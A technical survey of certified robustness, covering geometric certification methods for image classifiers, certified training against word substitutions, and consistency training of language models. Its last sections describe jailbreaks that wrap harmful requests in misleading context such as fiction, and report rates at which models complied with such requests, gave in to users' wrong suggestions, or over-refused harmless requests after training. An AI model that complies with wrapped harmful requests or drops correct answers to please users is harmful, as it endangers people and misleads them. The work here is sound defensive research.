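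These certificates come with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. The distillation papers measure this loss most directly because teacher and student have the same architecture. In De Palma's comparison on CIFAR-10, the student classified 81.55% of unaltered pictures correctly at 2/255, against 88.23% for its teacher. At 8/255 the student scored 55.13% and the teacher 78.16%. A network with 55% accuracy on ten classes would be of little use in most applications, even with certificates. Melis and colleagues report a loss of almost 20 points at 8/255. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's student scored 28.17% and its teacher 40.30%.

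At 8/255, the CC-Dist student networks withstood a strong set of attacks on 36.40% of the test images and had certificates for 35.05%, so their true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. At 2/255 it lies between 64.43% and 70.62%. Better verifiers could therefore raise the certified accuracy of these networks by at most about 1.4 points at 8/255 and about six points at 2/255. Larger gains would require different networks.

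SortNet is an architecture that keeps its Lipschitz constant at 1 or below for pixel noise, so a large enough margin on the original picture proves robustness. Melis and colleagues list it at 54.84% ordinary and 40.39% certified accuracy for 8/255, ahead of every ReLU network in the table on certified accuracy. At 2/255 it is far behind, with 67.72% and 56.94%. Müller and colleagues add that such an architecture can guarantee robustness to only one type of change at a time, so a design built for pixel noise gives no certificate for a rotation.

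## Certified training and verification for rotation, scaling and shear

Pixel noise that varies each pixel independently within a fixed range produces a box of possible pictures, which a verifier can use directly. Rotation, scaling and shear (which slants a picture by moving each row sideways in proportion to its height) change all the pixels together, so the verifier must first enclose the transformed pictures in a shape it can work with. If that shape is too large, verification fails even if the classifier labels every transformed picture correctly.

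### Why one box around a rotated picture is too large

For a given CIFAR-10 image, the rotation angle determines all 3,072 values of the rotated version, so the rotated versions form a curve in the space of all images. The average of two rotated versions shows two overlaid copies of the image, which no single rotation produces. Verifiers need a convex set, which contains every weighted average of its members, so the set must also include these averaged images.

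The simplest convex shape is a box that gives each pixel its own interval, but it can contain absurd pictures. For example, when a handwritten 1, drawn as a white stroke on black, is rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, the stroke sweeps over a region shaped like a bow tie. Away from the centre, each pixel in that region is white at some angles and black at others, so its interval runs from 0 to 1. The box therefore contains both a picture with only a dot in the middle and one with the whole bow tie filled in, and no sensible classifier would label both as a 1.

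Verifiers therefore cut the parameter range into splits, which are small intervals that they verify separately. Within a quarter of a degree the stroke hardly moves, and most pixel intervals are narrow. With $K$ splits, the picture has a certificate if

$$\underline m_j^{(k)} > 0 \quad \text{for every split } k = 1,\dots,K \text{ and every wrong label } j,$$

where $\underline m_j^{(k)}$ is a lower bound on the margin over label $j$ throughout split $k$. The splits together cover the whole range, with no gaps between them as there are on a test grid. If even one split fails, the picture gets no certificate for the range.

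Yang, Laurel and colleagues used 240 splits for MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees. The pixel intervals within a split were 0.010 wide on average, but the widest in a picture was typically 0.124. Pixel noise gives every pixel an interval of the same width. When several parameters vary, their numbers of splits multiply. The group's settings for combined shear, rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness on MNIST give $16 \times 64 \times 16 \times 1 \times 1 = 16{,}384$ splits per picture.

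### Interval bounds on the pixels

For each split, the verifier needs an interval for every pixel of the transformed image. Earlier programs computed these intervals one pixel at a time, which was too slow for training. The Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) of Yang, Laurel and colleagues computes them in parallel on a graphics processor.

Their worked example scales a picture of three by three pixels by up to 2% in either direction. The top left pixel has the value 0.55, its right neighbour 0.50, the pixel below it 0.53 and the diagonal neighbour 0.49. The calculation has three steps:

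1. Find where the pixel's content comes from. Each coordinate of the source point, measured from the centre, has a size between $1/1.02 \approx 0.98$ and $1/0.98 \approx 1.02$.
2. Compute intervals for the four interpolation weights. The pixel's own weight lies between 0.96 and 1, the weights of its two direct neighbours between 0 and 0.02, and the diagonal weight between 0 and 0.0004.
3. Multiply the weights by the pixel values and add. The result lies between 0.53 and 0.57.

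The true values run only from 0.53 to 0.55. The interval is about twice as wide because the calculation allows the pixel's own weight to be 1 while its neighbours' weights are 0.02, although the weights never sum to more than 1. Adding the intervals of two ReLUs that could not both be active caused the same kind of error.

The weights depend only on the transformation and the image size, so FGV computes them once for a whole batch. In larger images more than 99% of the weights are zero, and FGV stores only the nonzero ones. It computed rotation bounds for a batch of training images 8,000 to 20,000 times faster than an earlier program that ran on a CPU. Without a GPU, FGV was still more than 100 times faster.

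### Training on one random split per step

Certified Geometric Training (CGT), the group's training method, puts these intervals into the loss. Write $L_{\text{ver}}^{(k)}$ for the verified loss on split $k$, which interval bound propagation computes from the pixel intervals. The ideal loss is

$$L_{\text{ideal}}(x,y) = \kappa\,\ell(f(x),y) + \frac{1-\kappa}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{ver}}^{(k)}(x,y).$$

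Even this loss would be hard to turn into a certificate, because it averages over the splits, while a certificate requires every split to be verified. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) reports verification with splits of 0.0002 degrees, so there are 100,000 splits. A single split with a verified loss of 3 raises the average by only 0.00003. The average would have to be under 0.000007 to show on its own that every split is below the certifying threshold of $\ln 2$.

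The ideal loss is also far too slow to compute at every training step. In practice, CGT draws one random angle $\theta$ from the range and uses only the interval of half-width $\nu$ around it:

$$L_{\text{sampled}}(x,y) = \kappa\,\ell\big(f(T(x,\theta)),y\big) + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{ver}}^{[\theta-\nu,\,\theta+\nu]}(x,y).$$

On CIFAR-10, training runs for 120 epochs. The first 30 use the ordinary loss alone. Over the next 60, the interval grows from zero to its final width and $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0.5.

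A low value of the sampled loss certifies at most the interval it was computed on. For CIFAR-10 rotation, the final interval is 0.001 degrees wide and the full range is 20 degrees. Each picture receives one draw per epoch, so the draws from the 90 epochs after the first 30 cover at most 0.09 degrees, less than half a percent of the range. If the network mislabels a picture on a stretch of 0.1 degrees, there is a 63% chance that none of the 90 intervals touches it.

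A running average of the sampled loss does not close this gap either, because the weights change at every step. Yang, Laurel and colleagues write that the random draws enforce robustness over the whole range on average. This explains why the training helps, but it does not guarantee robustness for any individual picture.

The guarantee comes from freezing the weights after training and verifying all the splits of each picture. On CIFAR-10, the splits are one-fifth as wide as the intervals used in training. Verifying the 100,000 splits of one picture takes 0.465 seconds, so the test set of 10,000 pictures takes about 78 minutes.

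The main setting is the width of the training interval. The group suggests choosing a width that makes the widest pixel interval in a picture close to a typical pixel-noise limit, such as 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and narrowing it if accuracy suffers. The CIFAR-10 rotation network ended up at about one-eighteenth of that value, so the rule is only a starting point. For a combination of rotation and shear, training on intervals as narrow as the verification splits gave 73.5% ordinary and 45.6% certified accuracy. Wider training intervals raised certified accuracy to as much as 51.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy to 69.8%.

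### What Certified Geometric Training achieved

The table shows the group's results on full test sets. Each range extends in both directions, and the Tiny ImageNet figures are for a wide residual network.

| Dataset and transformation | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 99.1% | 94.2% | 0.00045 |
| MNIST, shifts of 2 pixels | 99.2% | 89.8% | 0.0090 |
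| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.1% | 92.6% | 0.0048 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 80.5% | 63.2% | 0.465 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2° and shear 2% | 70.1% | 51.0% | 0.263 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation 5° | 32.2% | 17.4% | 1.006 |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling 2% | 33.1% | 21.3% | 0.205 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shear 2% | 35.5% | 25.7% | 0.214 |

Nearly all handwritten digits are certified, but more than a third of CIFAR-10 test images have no certificate for a rotation of 10 degrees. Most Tiny ImageNet test images have none even for much smaller transformations.

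Another comparison covered four ways of training the CIFAR-10 rotation network, all verified with FGV. Plain augmentation with rotated pictures gave 83.7% ordinary accuracy and 0.04% certified accuracy. Adversarial training on pixel changes to the rotated pictures gave 76.7% and 38.8%, and interval training with a pixel-noise box around them gave 62.2% and 46.4%. CGT gave 80.5% and 63.2%, close to plain augmentation in ordinary accuracy and far ahead of every alternative in certified accuracy. It took about 6.1 seconds per epoch, compared with 5.1 for augmentation. The 0.04% does not show that augmented networks fail under rotation, because it measures only what FGV can prove about them.

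CGT also works for networks that predict a number, such as one the group trained to predict a steering angle from road photographs, with rotations of up to 2 degrees. The verifier computes the lowest and highest steering angles that any rotation in the range can produce, and the loss penalises the distance of each from the true angle. The certified error is the mean distance from the true angle to the lowest angle or to the highest, whichever mean is larger.

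| Training | Mean error, unrotated | Certified error | Mean width of certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with rotated pictures | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Same, with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

CGT was also more accurate than ordinary training on unrotated pictures. The group attributes this to interval training reducing overfitting, as dropout does by switching off random units during training. The width of 180 degrees means that the verifier could not rule out any output for the ordinary network, not that a 2-degree tilt would make that network swing the wheel from one side to the other.

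### DeepG's three steps

An older verifier, DeepG, which Balunović and others published in 2019, encloses the rotated pictures more tightly. It bounds each pixel between two straight lines that depend on the angle, so the enclosure keeps track of how pixels move together. In the example of the handwritten 1, a pixel on the left of the stroke's upper end turns white as one on the right turns black, and sloping bounds can exclude the picture in which both are black. Cohen and colleagues set out its method in three steps, which work as follows for the lower line of one pixel:

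1. **Fit a line under sampled values.** The program computes the pixel's value at several angles and finds the line that stays below all of them with the smallest average gap. If the values at 0, 1 and 2 degrees are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the best lower line is $0.2 + 0.2\theta$. It touches the first and last values and lies 0.1 below the middle one. Between the samples the true value may still drop below the line.
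2. **Bound the slope.** The program computes a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast the gap $r(\theta)$ between the pixel value and the line can change with the angle. Suppose $L$ is 0.4 per degree.
3. **Correct the error.** The program divides the interval into $N$ equal pieces, computes the gap at the midpoint $c_i$ of each piece, and shifts the line by

$$\delta = \min_i\, r(c_i) - \frac{L\,(\overline\theta - \underline\theta)}{2N},$$

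where $\underline\theta$ and $\overline\theta$ are the ends of the interval. With ten pieces and a smallest midpoint gap of −0.01, the correction is $-0.01 - 0.04 = -0.05$, and the final line $0.15 + 0.2\theta$ is below the pixel's value at every angle from 0 to 2 degrees.

The third step applies the covering argument for grids to one pixel instead of the whole network. A program can tightly bound how much a pixel's value changes with the angle, so the constant is small enough to be useful. This calculation doesn't involve the network. After the same steps for the upper line and for every pixel, a separate network verifier checks the margins.

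The 2019 program repeatedly halves the piece with the lowest bound until the error is below a chosen tolerance, rather than using equal pieces. In the first step, it also solves an optimisation problem for every pixel. Neither procedure suits a graphics processor.

### What Super-DeepG changed

Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wrote a program, Super-DeepG, that replaces both procedures. For the first step, they prove that the best line must touch at least one sampled value, since otherwise moving it up would reduce the gap. The program therefore tries each sampled value, uses a formula to find the best slope for a line through it, and keeps the best line overall. For the third step, it uses enough of the equal pieces described above to match DeepG's tolerance. It does these calculations for all pixels at the same time.

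For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees in splits of 1 degree, DeepG and Super-DeepG certified the same 98% of images, but DeepG took 210.72 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, both certified 65%, DeepG in 2,389.70 seconds per image and Super-DeepG in 7.58. With ten samples per pixel instead of 1,000, Super-DeepG took 1.90 seconds and lost no certificates.

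Much of the difference in speed comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on a processor without a graphics card. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepG ran more slowly in their tests than in the original paper. Yang, Laurel and colleagues had measured 78 seconds per image for DeepG on CIFAR-10, with the same range and certified share. Super-DeepG would be 10 to 40 times faster than that, not 315 times.

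*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) also tightens the enclosure. Its method, PWL, bounds each pixel's curve with several lines below and several above, and uses the tightest on each side at every angle. This helps most when a network verifier has to handle a wide range without splitting it. For a convolutional MNIST network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, the verifier certified 20% of images with single-line bounds and 48% with two-piece bounds. The difference was slight on a small two-layer network, because that network was verifiable only for changes so small that each pixel's curve was nearly straight.

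The network verifier also matters. On CIFAR-10 with 2 degrees of rotation and 2% shear, DeepG certified 54.2% of the correctly classified pictures. With a more precise network verifier, single-line bounds certified 65.0% and two-piece bounds 66.0%, so most of the gain came from the verifier.

The 2024 paper argues against cutting the range into many splits, because each one needs its own call to a slow, precise verifier. Super-DeepG's results weaken this argument. With splits of 6 degrees on MNIST, PWL certified 91% of pictures and Super-DeepG 86%. With splits of 1 degree, Super-DeepG certified all 98 pictures, out of 100, that the network classifies correctly. It took 0.40 seconds per picture, compared with 28.3 for PWL. Cohen and colleagues took PWL's figures from the published paper because they could not run the program, so the times come from different machines.

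### Training for the verifier or improving the verifier

Yang, Laurel and colleagues concluded that training networks to be certifiable and verifying them with a fast, imprecise program is more effective than verifying other networks precisely. Results from Super-DeepG give some reason to reconsider this. On networks trained with CGT, Super-DeepG uses much wider splits than FGV and certifies about as many pictures. The two programs take about the same time on CIFAR-10, but FGV is far faster on MNIST. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, however, FGV certified at most 23% of pictures for 10-degree rotations, even with splits of 0.000002 degrees and 443 seconds per picture, while Super-DeepG certified 65% with splits of 1 degree.

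In exact arithmetic, intervals with fine enough splits would certify every picture whose margins stay positive over the range, so something else must explain FGV's ceiling, possibly rounding. A rotation of 0.000002 degrees moves a point 15 pixels from the centre by about 0.0000005 pixels, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 15 are 0.00000095 apart. If FGV uses 32-bit numbers, it cannot represent such a movement reliably.

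On Tiny ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues verified a network from the 2024 verification competition that had not been trained for geometric transformations. The table compares it with the CGT networks, listing ordinary accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

| Tiny ImageNet | CGT, seven-layer network | CGT, wide residual network | Competition network, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 5° | 26.0% / 13.1% | 32.2% / 17.4% | 59% / 18% |
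| Scaling 2% | 26.1% / 15.2% | 33.1% / 21.3% | 59% / 36% |
| Shear 2% | 27.3% / 18.7% | 35.5% / 25.7% | 59% / 48% |

The competition network's figures come from only 100 pictures, so each could easily be off by five points or more. The difference in certified accuracy could therefore be due to chance for rotation, but it is too large for that for scaling and shear. FGV, with very fine splits, also certified 35% of the same network's pictures for scaling and 47% for shear. So for small scalings and shears, CGT gave up ordinary accuracy without any gain in certified accuracy over a network trained another way. The comparison cannot separate the effect of training from those of architecture and other settings. An obvious next experiment would be to train with Super-DeepG's tighter bounds in the loss.

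### Randomised smoothing

Methods that use interval or linear bounds must propagate them through every layer of the network, and the bounds get looser as the network grows. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. The smoothed model rotates the input by many random angles, runs the network on each version, and returns the most common output.

Suppose the random angles follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ around zero, and the network answers $y$ on a share $p$ of them. If someone has already rotated the picture by $\theta$, the random angles are centred on $\theta$ instead. In the worst case, all the angles at which the network answers $y$ lie on the side away from $\theta$, and the share of $y$ falls to

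$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{|\theta|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The share stays above one half, and the smoothed model keeps its answer, as long as $|\theta| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 10$ degrees and $p = 0.99$, the certificate covers rotations of up to 23.3 degrees. At 20 degrees, $y$ still wins at least 63% of the votes.

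This derivation assumes that two successive rotations equal one rotation by the summed angle, which is not true of pixel images because of interpolation. A valid certificate for them therefore also has to account for the interpolation error, which reduces the certified range or requires additional noise.

The certificate is probabilistic because $p$ has to be estimated by sampling. If the network answers $y$ at all of 10,000 randomly sampled angles, then $p$ is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the certified range to about 32 degrees at $\sigma = 10$, however good the network is. At that confidence, about ten of every 10,000 certificates could be false.

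A smoothing certificate also applies only to the smoothed model, so a developer who certifies that model and then deploys the bare network inside it to save time has no certificate for what users get. The smoothed model's vote can require up to 10,000 runs of the network per picture, as Yang, Laurel and colleagues note, whereas a CGT network needs one run and its certificate is deterministic. They concede that smoothing scales to larger datasets, and for networks too big for interval or linear bounds it may be the only way to get a certificate.

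### What a valid certificate leaves out

A certificate for rotations of up to 10 degrees does not cover a rotation of 11 degrees. Larger ranges are harder to certify because the pixel curves bend more over them. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, verified MNIST networks for a camera that turns sideways. They certified 76% of pictures for turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10.

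Separate certificates for rotation and shear do not guarantee safety when both are applied. A picture that is safe under every rotation of up to 2 degrees and every shear of up to 2% may fail under both together, because the combined pictures belong to neither set. Certifying the combination requires splitting the ranges of both parameters together. In the CGT results, the CIFAR-10 network for this small combination had lower ordinary and certified accuracy than the network for rotations of up to 10 degrees alone.

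The rule for filling empty corners is also part of the transformation. FGV fills them with black by default, and Yang, Laurel and colleagues show how to use other rules by padding the picture first and cropping it afterwards. Durand and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 for sideways turns of up to 2.5 degrees. They certified 34% of pictures with black filling and 42% with the picture's own content mirrored at the edge. In a real camera image the corners show whatever is in the scene, so neither figure strictly applies. Similarly, a certificate for bilinear interpolation does not cover the slightly different pixel values that another method produces. Gandikota and colleagues showed how strongly the choice of interpolation method can affect a network.

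### Camera motion

Many camera movements change the perspective of a picture, which no combination of rotation, scaling, shear and shift can reproduce. When the camera turns sideways or up and down, parallel lines in the picture can start to converge. When it moves forward, nearer parts of the scene change more than distant ones. For a flat surface such as a road sign or a runway, the change follows a formula called a homography. For a camera that turns sideways by an angle $\psi$, the pixel at horizontal distance $s$ from the picture's centre takes its content from the distance

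$$s_0 = f\,\tan\!\Big(\arctan\frac{s}{f} + \psi\Big),$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 100$ and a turn of 5 degrees, content moves by 8.7 pixels at the centre of the picture and by 11.4 pixels at $s = 50$. The vertical position changes as well, except on the horizontal line through the centre.

Durand and colleagues extended the piecewise-linear method to such changes. The main new difficulty is that the formula divides by a quantity that can reach zero. At that point the pixel's source goes to infinity and the slope has no bound. They show that, for their pictures, this happens only at turns of 72 degrees or more, far outside the ranges they verify. For smaller angles they derive the points where the slope can be steepest, which gives the Lipschitz constant for the correction step.

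Networks from the verification competition were then verified on 100 images per dataset, against rotations of up to 5 degrees and shifts of up to 1 metre.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting the horizon) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up and down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (sideways turn) | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 73% | 83% | 0% |
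| Vertical | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Under their assumptions, roll is a rotation of the picture and a sideways shift is a shear, both of which older verifiers cover. The networks do best on these two transformations on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the traffic signs, 178 checks timed out, so part of the 0% reflects the verifier's limits rather than proven failures. For the digits and small photographs, the angles are only indicative because the group had to assume a focal length.

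Their last test, the closest to a real use, concerns a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. Its developers had trained it on pictures of landing approaches without any robustness objective. Durand and colleagues certified only 16% of the test pictures for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. They read this as a practical vulnerability, but a missing certificate is weaker evidence than a picture on which the classifier fails. The result does show that nobody can yet prove much about how this network handles even tiny camera movements. The natural remedy is to apply certified training to camera motion, which they leave to future work.

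Their certificates hold for flat, unobstructed scenes photographed through a lens with known distortion. Pure camera rotations are an exception, because the formula for them is exact for any scene. A certificate for forward or sideways movement does not cover a truck parked in front of the sign, or the sides of a building that come into view as the camera moves.

### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that users expect more from a "guaranteed" model than certificates deliver, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. They also object to what they call detection without distinction, which rotation can illustrate. Suppose a network mislabels a photograph of a dog as an airplane at every angle from 15 to 35 degrees. If an attacker submits the photograph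 rotated by 25 degrees, a verifier that covers 5 degrees either way can issue a valid certificate for "airplane". In a laboratory, the true label exposes the error, but a deployed system has no true label to check against, and the certificate does not show that someone has altered the input.

One reply is that certificates were never meant to settle every question of security. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* defends certification for pixel noise as a minimum requirement and as a way out of the cycle in which each new attack defeats the previous defence, as happened to adversarial logit pairing within months. Yang, Laurel and colleagues similarly note that their certificates hold against any attacker, including one who knows the network and the defence. Both replies are right within the stated transformation set, but neither helps when the attacker goes outside it or has already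 transformed the input before the verifier receives it.

Many uses of these certificates involve no attacker. Cohen and colleagues, for example, want to verify that small geometric changes in normal operation do not alter the output of networks that detect runways. The detection problem matters less here because nobody is transforming the input to cause errors, but the choice of range matters more. Engineers have to show that the certified set covers the movements, lighting and lens effects that occur in service. That evidence has to come from measurements of the aircraft and its camera, because a verifier cannot supply it.

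## Rewording and added context in language models

Word substitution changes a sentence by whole words, so it produces a finite transformation set, unlike rotating a picture by any angle in a range. A program could in principle test every member, but the set is usually far too large because the choices multiply. A sentence of ten words with three permitted forms each has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ versions. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, count a median of $10^{31}$ versions per film review in IMDB, a standard dataset, and a maximum of $10^{271}$.

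Deciding which changes preserve the meaning is also harder. Jia and colleagues allowed each word at most eight substitutes, taken from its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) designed to keep opposites apart. They considered making a model treat all neighbouring words as the same word, but chains of neighbours would then have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good" and "terrible". A chain of small rotations turned a 6 into a 9 in the same way. Free paraphrase and added context, such as a user's opinion placed before a question, have no agreed list of permitted versions, so a verifier has no defined set to cover.

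### Certified training against word substitutions

In September 2019, Jia's group and a group at DeepMind both trained text classifiers on a verified loss. They used interval bound propagation, which others had already applied to pixel noise, and the new step was to enclose a set of words in intervals. The DeepMind work is Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*.

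Jia and colleagues enclose the vectors of a word's permitted substitutes in a box, which runs from the smallest to the largest value of each coordinate. If three synonyms have the vectors $(0.9, 0.1)$, $(0.7, 0.4)$ and $(0.6, 0.2)$, the box runs from 0.6 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second. One box per word covers every combination of substitutions. Boxes suit words better than rotated pixels, because an attacker can change each word independently of the others. But each box also contains vectors that belong to no permitted word, such as $(0.9, 0.4)$. To reduce this extra space, they trained an additional layer that rearranges the word vectors before the program computes the boxes. Without it, certified accuracy on held-out reviews never exceeded 52.2%.

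Huang and colleagues allowed only a few changes per text, for example up to three typing errors. A box would also contain texts with an error in every position, so they used a tighter shape. Let $x_0$ be the vector of the original text and $p_1, \dots, p_\delta$ the vectors of texts with one change each, all in different positions. The text with all $\delta$ changes is then an average of $\delta$ stretched single changes:

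$$x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{\delta}(p_i - x_0) \;=\; \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{\delta}\big[x_0 + \delta\,(p_i - x_0)\big].$$

The convex hull of the original text and all the stretched single changes therefore contains every text with up to $\delta$ changes. In the film-review data, the program has to pass at most about 206 such points through the first layer, whereas there can be as many as 1,436,026 texts with up to three errors.

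Because these sets are finite, Huang's group could also check every permitted version of short texts and so measure the true robust accuracy, which nobody can do for rotations. The table shows their results for film-review sentences with up to three typing errors. The attack searches for damaging changes one at a time.

| Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Correct on every version |
|---|---|---|---|
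| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random errors added (data augmentation) | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Verified loss | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training scored slightly higher than certified training under the attack, but its true robust accuracy was 47 points lower. This gap shrank when each sentence had fewer possible versions. With up to three synonym substitutions, which gave at most 5,136 versions per sentence, adversarial training reached 74.6% and certified training 76.5%.

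Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern on IMDB, where exhaustive checking is impossible. A convolutional network trained on four random rewordings of each review classified 35.2% of reviews correctly under an attack, and interval bounds certified only 0.3%. With certified training, the network classified 75.0% correctly under attack and the bounds certified 74.2%, so its true worst-case accuracy was within a point of both. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, against 89% for the ordinary network. Data augmentation did much better on a task with short sentences, reaching 68.5% under attack against 75.0% for certified training of the same kind of model. This is consistent with the explanation that a few random rewordings cannot represent the huge number of possible rewordings of a long review.

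Interval bounds did not work for the larger language models that came next. Both 2019 groups used small networks, and interval errors multiply with depth, as in image networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, which has many layers. Attention, the operation these models use to weigh the words of a text against each other, loosens the bounds further. If two words have attention scores anywhere between 0 and 1, the interval formula from Jia's group gives each word's weight an upper bound of $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$, although the two weights must sum to 1.

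Researchers turned to methods that need only a model's outputs. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes certified methods that apply to any model. The 2022 paper on causal intervention uses smoothing and reports certified accuracies of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews, still for word substitutions. Smoothing can also lower ordinary accuracy. In the same paper's comparison, an earlier method called SAFER dropped from 96% to 82% ordinary accuracy to gain some robustness.

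### Consistency training

Some of the best-known failures of large language models come from added context. A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer because the user has suggested a wrong one. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse by placing the request in a misleading context, such as a fictional story. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to a prompt with added context as it responds to the prompt alone.

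Let $x$ be the plain prompt, $x'$ the wrapped one, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes the response $y$ to $x$. The output-level method, which Chua and others introduced as bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), first samples a response from the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, on the plain prompt. It then trains the model to write that response to the wrapped prompt:

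$$L_{\text{out}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x).$$

Averaged over the sampled responses, this loss equals

$$H\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the original model's responses. The entropy does not depend on $\theta$, so training minimises a KL invariance penalty. With the probabilities from the earlier three-class example, $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ on the plain question and $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$ after the user suggests the second option, the average loss is 1.01, of which 0.80 is entropy and 0.21 is the penalty.

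This loss differs from the image penalties in two important ways. The 2019 image methods also trained on the true labels, but this loss doesn't use them, so it can't correct a wrong answer to the plain prompt. It also doesn't search for the worst wrapper. When one prompt has several wrappers, the loss in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) is a sum over them, so a high loss on one wrapper can go unnoticed among low losses on the others.

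The activation-level method, activation consistency training (ACT), compares the numbers inside the model instead of its responses. Write $h_\theta(x)[\ell,t]$ for the model's internal state after layer $\ell$ at token $t$, where a token is a word or part of one. The loss is the average over layers and tokens of

$$\big\lVert h_\theta(x')[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_0}(x)[\ell,t]\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

This method applies the squared-distance penalty inside the network instead of to the final scores. It can compare only tokens that both prompts share, so it covers only the text after the wrapper. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds versions that compare attention weights or other internal states.

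### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced ACT and compared it with BCT on four open Gemma models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before training, they simulated a penalty of zero over the prompt by overwriting the smallest model's internal states for the wrapped prompt with those for the plain one. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. They attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model still drawing on the suggestion while it writes.

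For sycophancy, the training prompts were multiple-choice questions in which the user preferred a wrong option, and the test questions came from a different set, MMLU. For jailbreaks, the group kept only training examples in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 per model. The test included kinds of wrapper not used in training. The table gives the share of questions on which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer, and the share of wrapped harmful requests it answered, out of 1,068 in one test set, ClearHarm.

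| Model | Avoids wrong suggestion: before | BCT | ACT | Answers harmful request: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |

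The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, and ordinary MMLU accuracy changed by less than three points either way. BCT was far better against jailbreaks, but it made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. The share of these requests that Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% on one benchmark and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another. These benchmarks contain only 105 and 86 prompts, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce these refusals.

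The figures show lower failure rates on the tested kinds of prompt, but they are averages over prompts with fixed wrappers. Like accuracy at a typical rotation, they give little information about the worst wrapper for each request. Of the 1,068 prompts, 31 (2.9%) still succeeded against Gemini. A low training loss also does not prove that the model's internal states are invariant. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the internal states that ACT tries to bring together.

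In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) changed the loss to use responses sampled from the model in training on the wrapped prompt. The loss compares the probability of each response under that model and prompt with its probability under the frozen original model on the plain prompt. On average this is $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x))$, with the transformed output as the first argument, as in the 2019 image penalty. Across three models, the rate of adopting the user's wrong answer was 15.4% before training, 11.2% with BCT and 8.1% with the new loss.

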